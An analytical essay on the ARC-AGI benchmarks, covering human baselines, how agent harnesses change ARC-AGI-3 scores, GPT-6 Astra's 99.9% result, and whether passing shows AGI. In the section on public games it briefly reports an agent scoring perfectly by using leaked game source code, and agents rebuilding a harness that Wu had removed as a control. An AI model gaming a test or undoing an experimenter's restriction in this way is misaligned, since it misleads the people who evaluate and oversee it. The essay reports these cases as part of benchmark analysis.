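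Estimates of how long the puzzles take people are even less consistent. The foundation says an average ARC-AGI-1 task takes 30 seconds, but participants in the independent study spent 6 minutes 39 seconds per attempt on the evaluation tasks, including time to draw the answer. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation has published averages of both 2.3 minutes and 300 seconds. The evidence for the claim that ARC-AGI-2 takes people ten times as long as ARC-AGI-1 is therefore weak.

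The date AI reached human level depends on the human standard used. On ARC-AGI-1, o3-preview's cheaper run scored 75.7% in December 2024, above the average person's 60.2%, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks. It took until 2026 for AI systems to match the share of puzzles that at least one person could solve. On ARC-AGI-2, AI systems passed the average person by early 2026 but still fell short of the foundation's figure of 100% for humans.

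### Which human level an AGI claim needs

"Human level" on ARC-AGI-3 could refer to at least four standards:

| Standard | What it measures | A claim it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Any solver | Whether people can finish the game at all | The game is a fair test |
| Average tester | Typical results, including failures | AI plays unfamiliar games as well as an ordinary person |
| Median finisher (since April 2026) | Typical efficiency among people who learned the level | AI learns these games as efficiently as people who can learn them |
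| Second-best tester (March 2026) | Efficiency of a strong player | AI learns these games better than most people |

The foundation's definition of AGI covers every skill that people can acquire. A system must therefore learn every game that people can learn, which makes the average tester too low a standard. A system that scored 48% might be unable to learn half the games. The efficiency part of the definition requires a comparison with people who acquired the skill, and the median finisher is a sensible choice for that comparison. The second-best tester was too strict a standard because the definition requires human efficiency, not the efficiency of the best testers.

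However, there may be no individual who meets this standard. Each tester played about nine games, so nobody has a score for the whole benchmark, and the baseline combines different people's results on different levels. A system that scores 100% has matched a composite player who never gets stuck. If "AGI" means a machine about as capable as an ordinary person, the system should instead be compared with the average tester, scored by the same formula on the same games. The foundation has published replays only for the public games, so outsiders can't make that comparison for the hidden games used for the official scores.

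In March 2026 the choice hardly mattered, because systems scored below 1%, far behind both the baseline and the average tester. It mattered by July, when OpenAI reported 38.3% on the public games under its own test conditions. That was far below the baseline but only about ten points below OpenAI's estimate for the average person. In September, OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra carried a statement that the model was "effectively reaching human parity", because it beat the baseline on 96% of levels. "Parity" understates that result, since a player who needs fewer moves than the median finisher on nearly every level is far better at these games than the average tester, at least when only moves count.

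## How the software around a model changes its ARC-AGI-3 score

In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation ran GPT-6 Astra on the same hidden games with two different harnesses, the software around the model. The model scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other. Anyone who cites an ARC-AGI-3 score therefore has to decide whether to attribute it to the model alone or to the model and its harness together.

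### What a harness controls

By itself, a language model keeps nothing from one request to the next. When it plays a game, the harness sends it a message before each move, and all it knows about the game so far is what that message contains. Whoever writes the harness has to decide several things:

- The harness can give a model's private reasoning back to it on the next turn or discard it.
- When the record of the game gets too long, the harness can drop the oldest moves or have them summarized, which OpenAI calls compaction.
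- The harness can offer tools, such as running code, saving files or searching a log of earlier moves.
- The instructions can tell the model only to win, or they can suggest how to explore, or even explain the game.

In the invented game with the white block, suppose the model works out on its tenth move that the striped tile turns a figure, and replies with only a key press. If the harness discards its reasoning, the next message shows which key it pressed and how the grid changed, but not what it concluded. It has to work out the tile's purpose again on every later move unless it writes the conclusion in a reply.

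The foundation's launch interface was very sparse. The whole prompt, which *ARC-AGI-3* prints, was five short sentences telling the model that it was playing a game, that it should win, and that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn. A model could therefore keep notes, but the prompt didn't suggest doing so, and the foundation provided no tools. The foundation called this testing without a harness, but it was still a harness in the ordinary sense, because some software had to control how much of the past the model could see.

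### The official scores

These are the main official results on the semi-private games:

| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Minimal, original prompt |
| By early July | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Minimal |
| By early July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Minimal, revised prompt |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Minimal |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Minimal |
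| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% | Not stated |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.37% | Not stated |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | Not stated |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not stated |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not stated |

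The early scores aren't strictly comparable with the later ones. When ARC Prize published the Opus 4.8 result, it changed the prompt to explicitly invite the model to carry notes forward. It would not retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Some of the rise from 0.5% to 1.5% may therefore come from the prompt. Opus 5's score has a different limitation, because ARC Prize had little time before the release and tested the model only at high reasoning effort, not at the maximum.

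The bigger problem is that the results list on ARC Prize's website has a single column for ARC-AGI-3 and doesn't show which harness was used. The column shows 99.95% for GPT-6, which matches the Provider Adapter run, but the 7.78% for GPT-5.6 Sol dates from before the foundation reported results with that harness. The best score in the column jumps from 30% to almost 100% in under six weeks, and part of that jump comes from a change in test conditions.

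The list also contains some very low recent scores. Inkling 2 Small, released in November by Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Such a model may be bad at learning games, or it may have played without the memory features other models had, and the list doesn't show which.

### OpenAI's two settings

Sol's score puzzled OpenAI, so it began looking into the harness. The model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, yet it scored 7.8% on simple puzzle games. The foundation said at the time that Sol understood the games but reasoned poorly about them. According to the analysis Alberto quotes, Sol almost always worked out the core mechanics, but as problems got deeper, "the model can't compose what it's learned into a working plan."

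OpenAI read the records of Sol's games and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell this leaves room for at most 42 grids. In a long game, Sol would no longer see its opening moves, from which a player learns what the keys do.

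OpenAI then ran the public games with two settings that it uses in ChatGPT and its coding assistant, Codex. One keeps the model's reasoning between turns, and the other summarizes old history instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. It thought for less time before each action because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch.

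OpenAI had an interest in this result, which came from the public games. It still casts doubt on the foundation's diagnosis, because a model that can't remember its own plans will appear unable to plan. But even with its memory restored, Sol fell far short of the human baseline, so poor memory was only part of the problem.

The foundation replied that it used a standardized approach without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the main point in dispute is whether the foundation had connected to OpenAI's models through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If it had, the common interface was less neutral than it looked, and Opus 5's lead over Sol in July would partly reflect the missing features.

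### The Astra test

When OpenAI released Astra, the foundation published results for both conditions. Its Standard harness is the minimal interface, in which the model chooses what to write in its notes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, as OpenAI had recommended. ARC Prize ran each at six levels of reasoning effort:

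| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

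Scores span 45 points with the Standard harness, where they depend heavily on how much reasoning the model does before each move, but only about three points with the Provider Adapter. A model needs much less reasoning per turn when it retains its understanding of the game than when it must reconstruct that understanding every turn.

The most surprising result is in the bottom row. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. If "none" means that the model does no private reasoning, the adapter had no reasoning to preserve, so the gain at that setting would have to come from how it handled the history of the game. The foundation hasn't tested the two features separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes at the other settings.

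Runs at higher effort levels also mostly cost less, probably because a model that thinks less makes more moves, and each move requires another request with the history attached. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens in total. Across all runs, those with the Provider Adapter were about 3.7 times as fast.

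The runs still cost much more per game than human testers were paid. Across the 55 semi-private games, the 99.9% run cost an average of about $342 per game and the 62.7% run about $475. The foundation paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. All twelve Astra runs also exceeded the $10,000 limit per run in ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*.

The same policy calls for one run at each setting, with no averaging. As a result, three different Provider Adapter scores for Astra have appeared in print. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI's draft announcement gave 98.6%, the result at maximum effort, and that the published version gave 99.99%. The foundation's report gives 99.9% as the best result. Picking the best of six runs makes little difference here, because the worst was 96.7%.

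### How Astra played

In the Provider Adapter run at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, the foundation had expected that even an AI that could finish the games would need far more exploration than a person. It now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a leading model that understands a game's mechanics usually plays it about as efficiently as people do. That pattern fits the low official scores of the spring better than slow but steady learning does.

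Astra's notes give some idea of how it represented the games. In a game called s5i5, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a sequence of changes to mechanisms it identified by colour number. Another entry, "9−=(39,4)", recorded where to click to operate a control. In the game wa30, it noted the turn number, its position, that it was carrying nothing and that it was facing west. The foundation calls this an algebraic shorthand that the model invented as it played. Compact notation helps a player that has to fit everything it knows about a game into a short message to itself.

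Opus 5 had already used some similar shorthand. In July, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that the model had translated games into algebraic notation and written equations for reflections. But the foundation says that Astra's notes stood out for their precision and density.

The foundation also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a research harness that lets a model write and run code. In tu93, a maze with guards, Astra wrote a program to find its way, then added one for combat and another to predict where the patrols would move. It used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. The foundation treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

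### Why 99.9% against 7.8% misleads

Many reports of Astra's launch compared its 99.9% score with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web made this comparison in its launch coverage and later corrected it. Astra got its score with the Provider Adapter and Sol with the minimal interface, so comparing the scores attributes the effect of the new harness to the new model.

With the minimal interface for both models, Astra scores 62.7% and the earlier model 7.8%, which is still an eightfold rise in two months. Of the 92 points between 7.8% and 99.9%, 55 separate the two models under similar conditions, and the other 37 were gained when the foundation changed Astra's harness.

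The other fair comparison would give both models the adapter, but Sol has no official semi-private score with it. On the public games, OpenAI's settings multiplied Sol's score by 2.9. If they did the same on the semi-private games, Sol would score about 22%. This rough estimate suggests that Astra has a large lead in either condition, and that the jump from a near-zero score to a near-perfect one is partly due to the adapter.

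### Perfect scores on the public games

Several developers have announced near-perfect scores with their own harnesses. Nearly all of these scores come from the 25 public games, often because the developers have no alternative. *Continual-ARC* (2026) notes that nobody outside ARC Prize can use the hidden games.

*Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from the makers of Strands Agents, is typical. They ran Opus 5 with their software for building AI agents and compared the resulting 99.95% with the model's official 30.16%, as a sign of "how much intelligence gets left on the table without a harness". Their run covered 25 games, the size of the public set, while the official figure comes from the 55 semi-private ones. The harness kept a searchable log of every board and let the model write scripts, of which it wrote 734. Its method came from PRO-LONG, whose developers had tested ARC-AGI-3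 for the foundation before its launch. The Strands team nonetheless describes the harness as minimal and identical to what its customers use.

The Next Web repeats a similar comparison, saying that a harness by the chip company NVIDIA took Opus 5 from 30.2% to completing every level. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists NVIDIA's system, AVO, among those tested on the public set.

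It isn't clear whether the public or the hidden games are harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the hidden games as significantly more difficult for both people and AI, while the testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. Sol's official scores of 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones fit the paper's description, but one model's scores aren't enough to show which description is right. Until the foundation explains the contradiction, nobody can convert a score on the public games into an official one.

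Public games also allow a kind of cheating that hidden games prevent. *Kepler* (Wu, 2026) reports that an agent got a perfect but invalid score because the games' source code had leaked into its environment. Wu's final run with Opus 5 scored 100% on all 25 games, using one fixed configuration and no repeated attempts to improve the score. It matched or beat the human baseline on 181 of 183 levels. GPT-5.6 Sol did nearly as well in the same harness, and 48 of the 50 combinations of game and model reached 100%. Wu concludes that public scores now barely distinguish between systems.

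These results do show that Opus 5 and Sol can solve all or nearly all of the public games when they can keep records and run code. This is evidence about the models themselves, since a weaker model would not write working solvers for games it didn't understand. It is harder to say whether the same setups would do as well on unseen games. *Continual-ARC* offers some evidence that the newer Opus 5.5 would. Agents running on Opus 5.5 wrote 28 new games that were deliberately unlike the public ones, and the model solved all 112 levels it played. However, several of the games are versions of well-known puzzles, and a model may find games written by copies of itself unusually easy.

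### Memory and game-specific help

Harnesses that raise scores do so in very different ways:

| What the harness adds | Model | Score without | Score with | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained reasoning and compaction | GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% | Public |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | GPT-6 Astra (max effort) | 62.7% | 98.6% | Semi-private |
| Code, memory and a 50-line set of instructions | GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 85.1% | Public |
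| Strategies built by hand | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 97.1% | One public game, TR87 |
| Strategies built by hand | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | One public game, BP35 |
| Another model's manuals for the same games | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.33% | 96.42% | Public |

Retained reasoning and compaction contain no information about ARC-AGI-3, and they also help a programmer who uses Codex to repair software. The manuals do contain information about the games. In *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, Bedi (2026) gave Gemini 3.7 Flash instructions that GPT-5.6 had written after playing. The smaller model's score rose to 96.42%, and Agno, the software company that published the work, found that the model used a third as many tokens per game. Supplying a manual may save a business money, but it leaves the player much less to learn.

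The two rows for Opus 4.6 come from an experiment the foundation arranged before the launch. It hired researchers to build harnesses, showed them only three of the public games, and then tested the harnesses on all 25. Results were either very good or very bad. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of TR87 but did not raise its score on BP35.

The foundation concluded from this that the format in which models receive the grid can't be holding them back, since a model scored 97.1% with the same format. The evidence supports this for TR87, but BP35 might still be hard for a model to perceive, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues in its subtitle that perception, not planning, governs results on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation also concluded that engineered harnesses don't help on games their designers haven't seen. That is too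 sweeping, because TR87 was not one of the three games the researchers had worked with.

Later results also count against it. SARBLOH, the system in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, scored 16.53% on the hidden games of the 2026 prize competition. It had to run a small open model on one graphics processor, without internet access, for no more than nine hours. Sol, a far larger model, scored 7.8% with the minimal interface. The comparison is loose because they played different sets of hidden games. Still, a harness built for ARC-AGI-3 evidently can carry over to new ARC-AGI-3 games. These results can't show that the underlying model would learn anything else more easily.

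Tools such as code and files fall between memory and game-specific help, because they are general but a harness's instructions can tell the model how to use them on this particular test. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which lists mostly unverified scores, shows how much the instructions might matter. ARC Prize's adaptation of OpenClaw, a general agent harness with memory and code tools, scored 5.2% on the public games. Another harness, into which ARC Prize put as much human intelligence as it could, scored 95.3%. The two runs may have used different models, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap.

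Stronger models seem to need less of this guidance. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), the source of the 85.1% in the table, describes how the team replaced a system of six specialized agents with a single agent that had 50 lines of instructions. The earlier system had 1,821 lines of role prompts and 4,690 lines of code for checking the model's theories about a game.

### Which condition is fairer

The foundation has good reasons to keep a common minimal interface. If every company uses its own harness, a higher score may reflect better software around a similar model. Evaluators would then measure the human intelligence that went into the harness, which Chollet's definition tries to exclude. The Standard harness also keeps the model's notes visible, whereas nobody at the foundation can read the hidden reasoning that the Provider Adapter passes along. The foundation also believes that a future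 AGI should be able to manage with the minimal interface, just as a capable person could presumably play well using only written notes.

OpenAI replies that the minimal interface tests a model under conditions in which nobody uses it. The company trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, which its products preserve. The Next Web objects that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while the product on sale is a model. But the adapter uses documented features that any paying developer can switch on, and ChatGPT and Codex users get them automatically, so most customers are buying the assembled system.

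The comparison with people also favours OpenAI's side. The foundation's policy says that it tries to give people and machines exactly the same test, and its human players could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter comes closer to this than the Standard harness, so it seems better for testing whether a system learns a game as efficiently as a person. The Standard harness is more useful for tracking progress from one model to the next, as long as the foundation keeps the prompt the same and labels the results.

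But the model and its harness will be hard to separate. When Wu removed the harness as a control, the agents rebuilt it. *ARC-AGI-3* concedes that a company may already run tools behind its interface, where testers can't see them, and predicts that companies will build the best general ideas from independent harnesses in there too. Its example is step-by-step reasoning, which outside researchers first got from GPT-3 by prompting and OpenAI later built into o1. If a company did the same with memory management, it could raise its Standard score without changing the underlying model.

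## Whether passing ARC-AGI shows that a system is AGI

GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 is about as close to a pass as a benchmark result can be, whichever harness is fairer. Within days, OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive had both said that AGI was here. The ARC Prize Foundation would not say so, although it had long cited low scores on its tests as evidence that AGI had not arrived. It can hold that failing the tests shows a system is not AGI without holding that passing them shows it is, because the two inferences rest on different premises.

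### The argument from failure

According to Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, Greg Kamradt thinks that a collection of tricky puzzle games is one way to prove that current AI is not as smart as people. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. An AGI can learn anything that people can learn, as efficiently as they do.
2. People can learn these puzzles and games without training.
3. This system cannot learn them, or needs far more experience to do so.
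4. Therefore, this system is not AGI.

If the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. ARC Prize wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt," when it released its data on human players in April 2026. That data can support only the second premise. The evidence for the third was the leading models' scores, which were below 1% at the launch.

The first premise is the foundation's definition of AGI. People who use "AGI" to mean a system that can do most paid work can reject this premise, because such a system might keep a company's accounts and still be very bad at unfamiliar games. For them, the argument doesn't apply to AGI in their sense.

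The second premise is true of some people but not of everyone. Only two of the 12 people who played a game called sp80 finished it, and only 15 of the 54 who played lp85 did. If failing to finish one game showed a lack of general intelligence, most of these players would lack it, and people are the only known example of general intelligence. So the argument can't justify demanding a perfect score. It is much stronger when applied to a system that scores below 1%, because the average tester scored about 48% by OpenAI's estimate.

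The third premise is the easiest to get wrong, because a system can fail for reasons other than an inability to learn. It may misread a grid given as rows of digits, lose its earlier reasoning between moves, or reach the limit on actions. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness but learned nearly every game with the Provider Adapter, so the 62.7% mostly reflects how well it keeps notes.

Testers can reduce this problem by changing the harness, the input format and the budget. If a system still fails under every reasonable combination, the most likely explanation is that it can't learn the games.

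### The argument from success

The argument in the other direction needs more:

1. The puzzles and games are a fair sample of what people can learn.
2. Nobody specially prepared this system for them.
3. The system learned them as efficiently as people do.
4. Therefore, the system can learn anything that people can, as efficiently as they do, and is AGI.

Even if all three premises were true, they would only make the conclusion likely, because the argument generalizes from a sample to everything people can learn. Some versions omit the sampling premise and rest only on the claims that an AGI would pass and that this system passed. Those claims don't show that the system is AGI, because a system that isn't AGI might also pass, just as people who aren't doctors can take a pulse.

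The games are too alike to be a good sample of human skills, so passing them is weak evidence that a system has other skills. The 55 semi-private games all come from one studio, use the same grid and the same few controls, and take most players minutes. They don't include learning a language, caring for a patient or winning a client's trust. Nobody has a list of all human skills from which to draw a random sample.

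If the ARC-AGI-3 games measured general learning, a large gain on them should usually come with gains elsewhere. Astra scored eight times as high as Sol with the minimal interface. The Next Web reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own tests of AI models, gave Astra 61 on its broad Intelligence Index, the same as the model it replaced. Astra did better than that model at long knowledge-work tasks but worse at banking support and scientific programming. The flat score makes the ARC-AGI-3 result look less like a measure of general improvement, but it doesn't rule out better learning, because such indexes largely reward what a model already knows and can do.

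The premise about preparation is hard for outsiders to check. The foundation released three preview games in July 2025, almost 14 months before Astra, so developers had time to study the format and train models on imitations of the games.

### The creator's reasons, in 2024 and 2026

When o3-preview scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, Chollet rejected the argument that passing the test showed it was AGI. He granted in ARC Prize's report that the model was arguably approaching human level within the test's domain, but it still failed some very easy tasks, which he took as a sign of fundamental differences from human intelligence. It failed about 9% of the public tasks even with 1,024 attempts at each, though people found them straightforward. Chollet also expected the next version of the benchmark to be much harder for o3 than for people.

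These reasons are arguments from failure, since they point to easy tasks that o3 failed or would probably fail. They were good reasons at the time, but they would no longer apply if a later system solved every test the foundation had made.

Astra came close to doing that on the semi-private games, but ARC Prize still said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because ARC-AGI-3 has a tightly bounded scope and format, with deterministic mechanics and closed-ended goals. In a deterministic game, pressing the same key in the same situation always has the same effect, so a player who has worked out a rule can rely on it. A teacher who repeats a successful lesson with another class can't be sure it will work again. The goals are closed-ended because a designer has chosen what counts as winning, and the level ends when the player gets there. In much of life, people must also decide what is worth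 doing and when they have done it well enough.

This objection undermines the claim that the games are a fair sample of what people can learn. But it was equally true when ARC-AGI-3 launched, and no score on the benchmark could have resolved it.

The foundation also wrote that it had made clear at launch that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI". Neither ARC Prize's launch announcement nor the technical paper contains that warning, though Chollet gave Fast Company a similar one. The paper instead says the official leaderboard should help the public sense how close leading models are to human-level general intelligence.

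Other statements by the foundation could easily lead readers to make the argument from success. ARC Prize says on its website that "we can declare the arrival of AGI" when an artificial system matches the learning efficiency of humans. Its Astra report says that the model "matched and surpassed human parity" by ARC-AGI-3's measure of action efficiency. Together, these statements don't imply that Astra is AGI, because the first is about human learning in general and the second is about a set of games, but the foundation could have made that clearer.

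Another reason for doubt, given in *ARC-AGI-3*, is that the models' reasoning depends on knowledge of a domain in a way that human reasoning doesn't. The foundation wrote this in spring 2026, when models could barely play its games. Astra's results weaken this argument, unless Astra was trained on many similar games.

### Small networks and symbolic programs

A system can score respectably on ARC without being able to do much else. The Tiny Recursive Model, a puzzle-solving network with only seven million parameters, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize (2025). Its ARC-AGI-1 score lies between the released o3's scores at low and medium effort, though the results may come from different sets of tasks. By contrast, GPT-4o could write essays and computer code but scored 5% on ARC-AGI-1.

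The Tiny Recursive Model built on an earlier small network, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. Vakde reports in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that his small network scores the same as both. He trained it from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card, using the public training puzzles and the worked examples from the test puzzles.

CompressARC is smaller still, with 76,000 parameters. For each puzzle, it starts from random parameter values and uses no data from other puzzles, searching for the shortest description of that puzzle's examples. It solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on a consumer graphics card.

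Case and Danger's solver scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks without a neural network. A variant of it can recover differential equations from noisy data, so the method isn't strictly limited to puzzles, but it is clearly not AGI. Case and Danger say that ARC was designed to detect a bare minimum of fluid intelligence, not the arrival of AGI. They compare its role to that of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits long used as a beginner's exercise in machine vision.

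There was a similar case with the games before their official launch. StochasticGoose, which won the foundation's 2025 preview contest, used a small network that learned which moves were likely to change the screen. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games. The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, mapped the game states it had seen and scored 6.71%. The foundation describes both as searching widely in the hope of winning by chance. In March 2026, the best general-purpose model scored 0.50% on the 55 semi-private games. The gap is only suggestive because the sets of games were different, but a narrow program could evidently make some progress on this kind of game, while a far more versatile model made almost none.

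None of these systems passed. Their results show that a system can score 45% on the first version, or 12% on a few games, without general ability, but they can't show that a system could score 99.9% without it.

They are also less awkward for Chollet's theory than they seem. Apart from what its designer built into it, CompressARC begins each puzzle with almost no relevant knowledge and sees only a few examples. By the 2019 formula, it may therefore show more intelligence on a puzzle it solves than o3 does on the same puzzle. That result is coherent for grid puzzles, and becomes absurd only if someone treats efficient learning of one kind of puzzle as general intelligence.

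### How much a pass should change one's mind

A worked example shows why a failure can be much more informative than a pass. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that before the test, someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is AGI, and that an AGI would pass 95% of the time. Let *q* be the chance that a system that isn't AGI passes anyway. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a system that passes is AGI:

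$$P(\text{AGI} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.10}{0.95 \times 0.10 + q \times 0.90}$$

If *q* is 5%, this comes to 0.095/0.140, or about 68%. If *q* is 50%, it is 0.095/0.545, or about 17%. The same calculation for a failure gives the last column:

| Chance that a non-AGI system passes | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 17% | 1.1% |

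A pass could leave this person fairly confident that the system is AGI or still very doubtful, depending on *q*. A failure reduces their belief to about 1% in both cases.

How strongly a failure counts against a system being AGI depends mainly on the assumption that an AGI would almost always pass. If a bad harness meant that an AGI would pass only 60% of the time, a failure would leave the person's belief at 4% when *q* is 5%, and at 8%, barely changed, when *q* is 50%.

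Nobody can directly measure *q*, the probability that a non-AGI system passes, because that would require knowing which systems are AGI without using the test. *q* is probably low when a format is new and higher once developers have had time to practise. Between September and mid-November 2026, six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored above 96% on ARC-AGI-3. Anyone who thinks most of these models aren't AGI has to accept that non-AGI systems can pass quite often.

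Passing all three versions of ARC-AGI is stronger evidence than passing one, but weaker than passing three independent tests. If the tests were independent and *q* were 50%, three passes would raise the belief that a system is AGI from 10% to 43%. The true figure would be lower because the same organisation made all three with the same core knowledge in mind, and training that helps with one may help with another.

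### The charge of moving the goalposts

If every pass leads to a harder test, AI developers may suspect that no result would ever be enough. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* calls moving the goalposts the biggest mistake that independent parties make. Its main example is the AI critic Gary Marcus. Forrester says he helped develop a definition of AGI but then shifted the debate to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence.

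The foundation could face a similar complaint, since it has replaced its test twice and is planning another version. But it has always been open about making new versions as AI improves. It announced the second version along with o3's results and said it had been working on that version since 2022. It was already building ARC-AGI-3 in 2025, when the best verified score on ARC-AGI-2 was 54%.

In December 2024, Chollet wrote that AGI will be here when creating tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI "becomes simply impossible". That would also end the series, and this criterion stays the same even though the tests change. On this view, passing one version shows only that the designers must look for other tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI.

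AI has closed the gap on each version of ARC-AGI faster than on the one before. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before o3-preview, ARC-AGI-2 about 16 months before a model scored above 90%, and ARC-AGI-3 just over five months. Under Chollet's criterion, this trend would be expected as AI approached AGI, but it would also be expected if companies had started to put more effort into ARC once it was famous.

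A single suitable task is enough to show that a gap remains and Chollet's criterion has not been met. Failing to find such a task can't conclusively show that the criterion has been met, because the designers may have overlooked one. According to the technical paper, thinking of new games was often harder than building them, so a team could run out of ideas while people still had many advantages over AI.

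The criterion also depends on what counts as easy and whether physical tasks are included. The foundation accepted bp35 as easy enough for people although only two of 14 testers finished it. Excluding physical tasks would leave out much of what people can learn, but including them would add tasks such as making a bed, which is hard for any model without a body.

A test for AGI could give independent teams a year and a fixed budget to find tasks that most adults can do and a given system can't, with agreed rules about which tools are allowed and whether tasks can require a body. If several capable teams found no such tasks, that would be stronger evidence of AGI than any score on a test written beforehand, though still not proof.

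The foundation's plans might make the goalpost objection more convincing. After Astra, it said it was exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves and use those improvements to make more. Ordinary people invent things without a set goal, such as games and recipes, but hardly anyone can design a better AI system. If the foundation used poor results on that task to deny that a system was AGI, it would abandon its own rule that the tasks should be easy for people.

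### How the foundation's forecasts turned out

The foundation's judgement about what current AI lacks guides its choice of tests, so its record of predictions matters.

| Date | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, even with high compute | Probably right: the released o3 scored 3.0% at medium effort, but it was a different model |
| December 2024 | A smart person could score over 95% on ARC-AGI-2 without training | Unconfirmed: the reported average for people is 60% |
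| December 2024 | Performance for a given cost would improve dramatically over months and years | Right |
| December 2025 | General methods for refining answers would move behind companies' interfaces | Largely right, judging by OpenAI's built-in context management |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-3 would require new ideas | Unclear: Astra passed nine months later, but nobody had said what would count as a new idea |
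| Before March 2026 | AI would still need more actions than people, even when it could finish the games | Wrong for Astra |

The forecast about o3 was safe, because 3% is far below 30%. The claim about smart people is harder to assess. *ARC Prize 2025* states that people can solve every task, but that statement combines the successes of many testers, so it doesn't show that any one of them would score 95%.

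The foundation reported that it had been wrong about action efficiency. Astra may be closer to human learning than the foundation expected AI to be by now, or playing these games efficiently may require less general intelligence than it thought. The foundation seems to accept both explanations in part, since it calls Astra a step change in capability but is looking for different abilities to test. The second explanation matters for any future pass, because if even the designers can't predict which abilities AI will continue to lack, their belief that a test requires general intelligence is weak evidence that it does.

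### The claims of September 2026

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the more cautious of the two famous claims about Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he ended a press briefing on 3 September with the words quoted in the title, but presented the arrival of AGI as his personal belief and left users to decide. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and saying it was "not unreasonable to feel" that the AGI era had begun.

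The Next Web wrote that OpenAI declared the AGI era because of the 99.9% score. Brockman posted that ARC-AGI-3 was saturated, but in his reported remarks at the briefing he did not present the score as proof of AGI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he agreed that the definition of AGI was still unsettled. He also praised Alan Turing for replacing the vague question of whether a machine is intelligent with a test the machine could pass or fail. He did not propose an equivalent test for AGI at the briefing.

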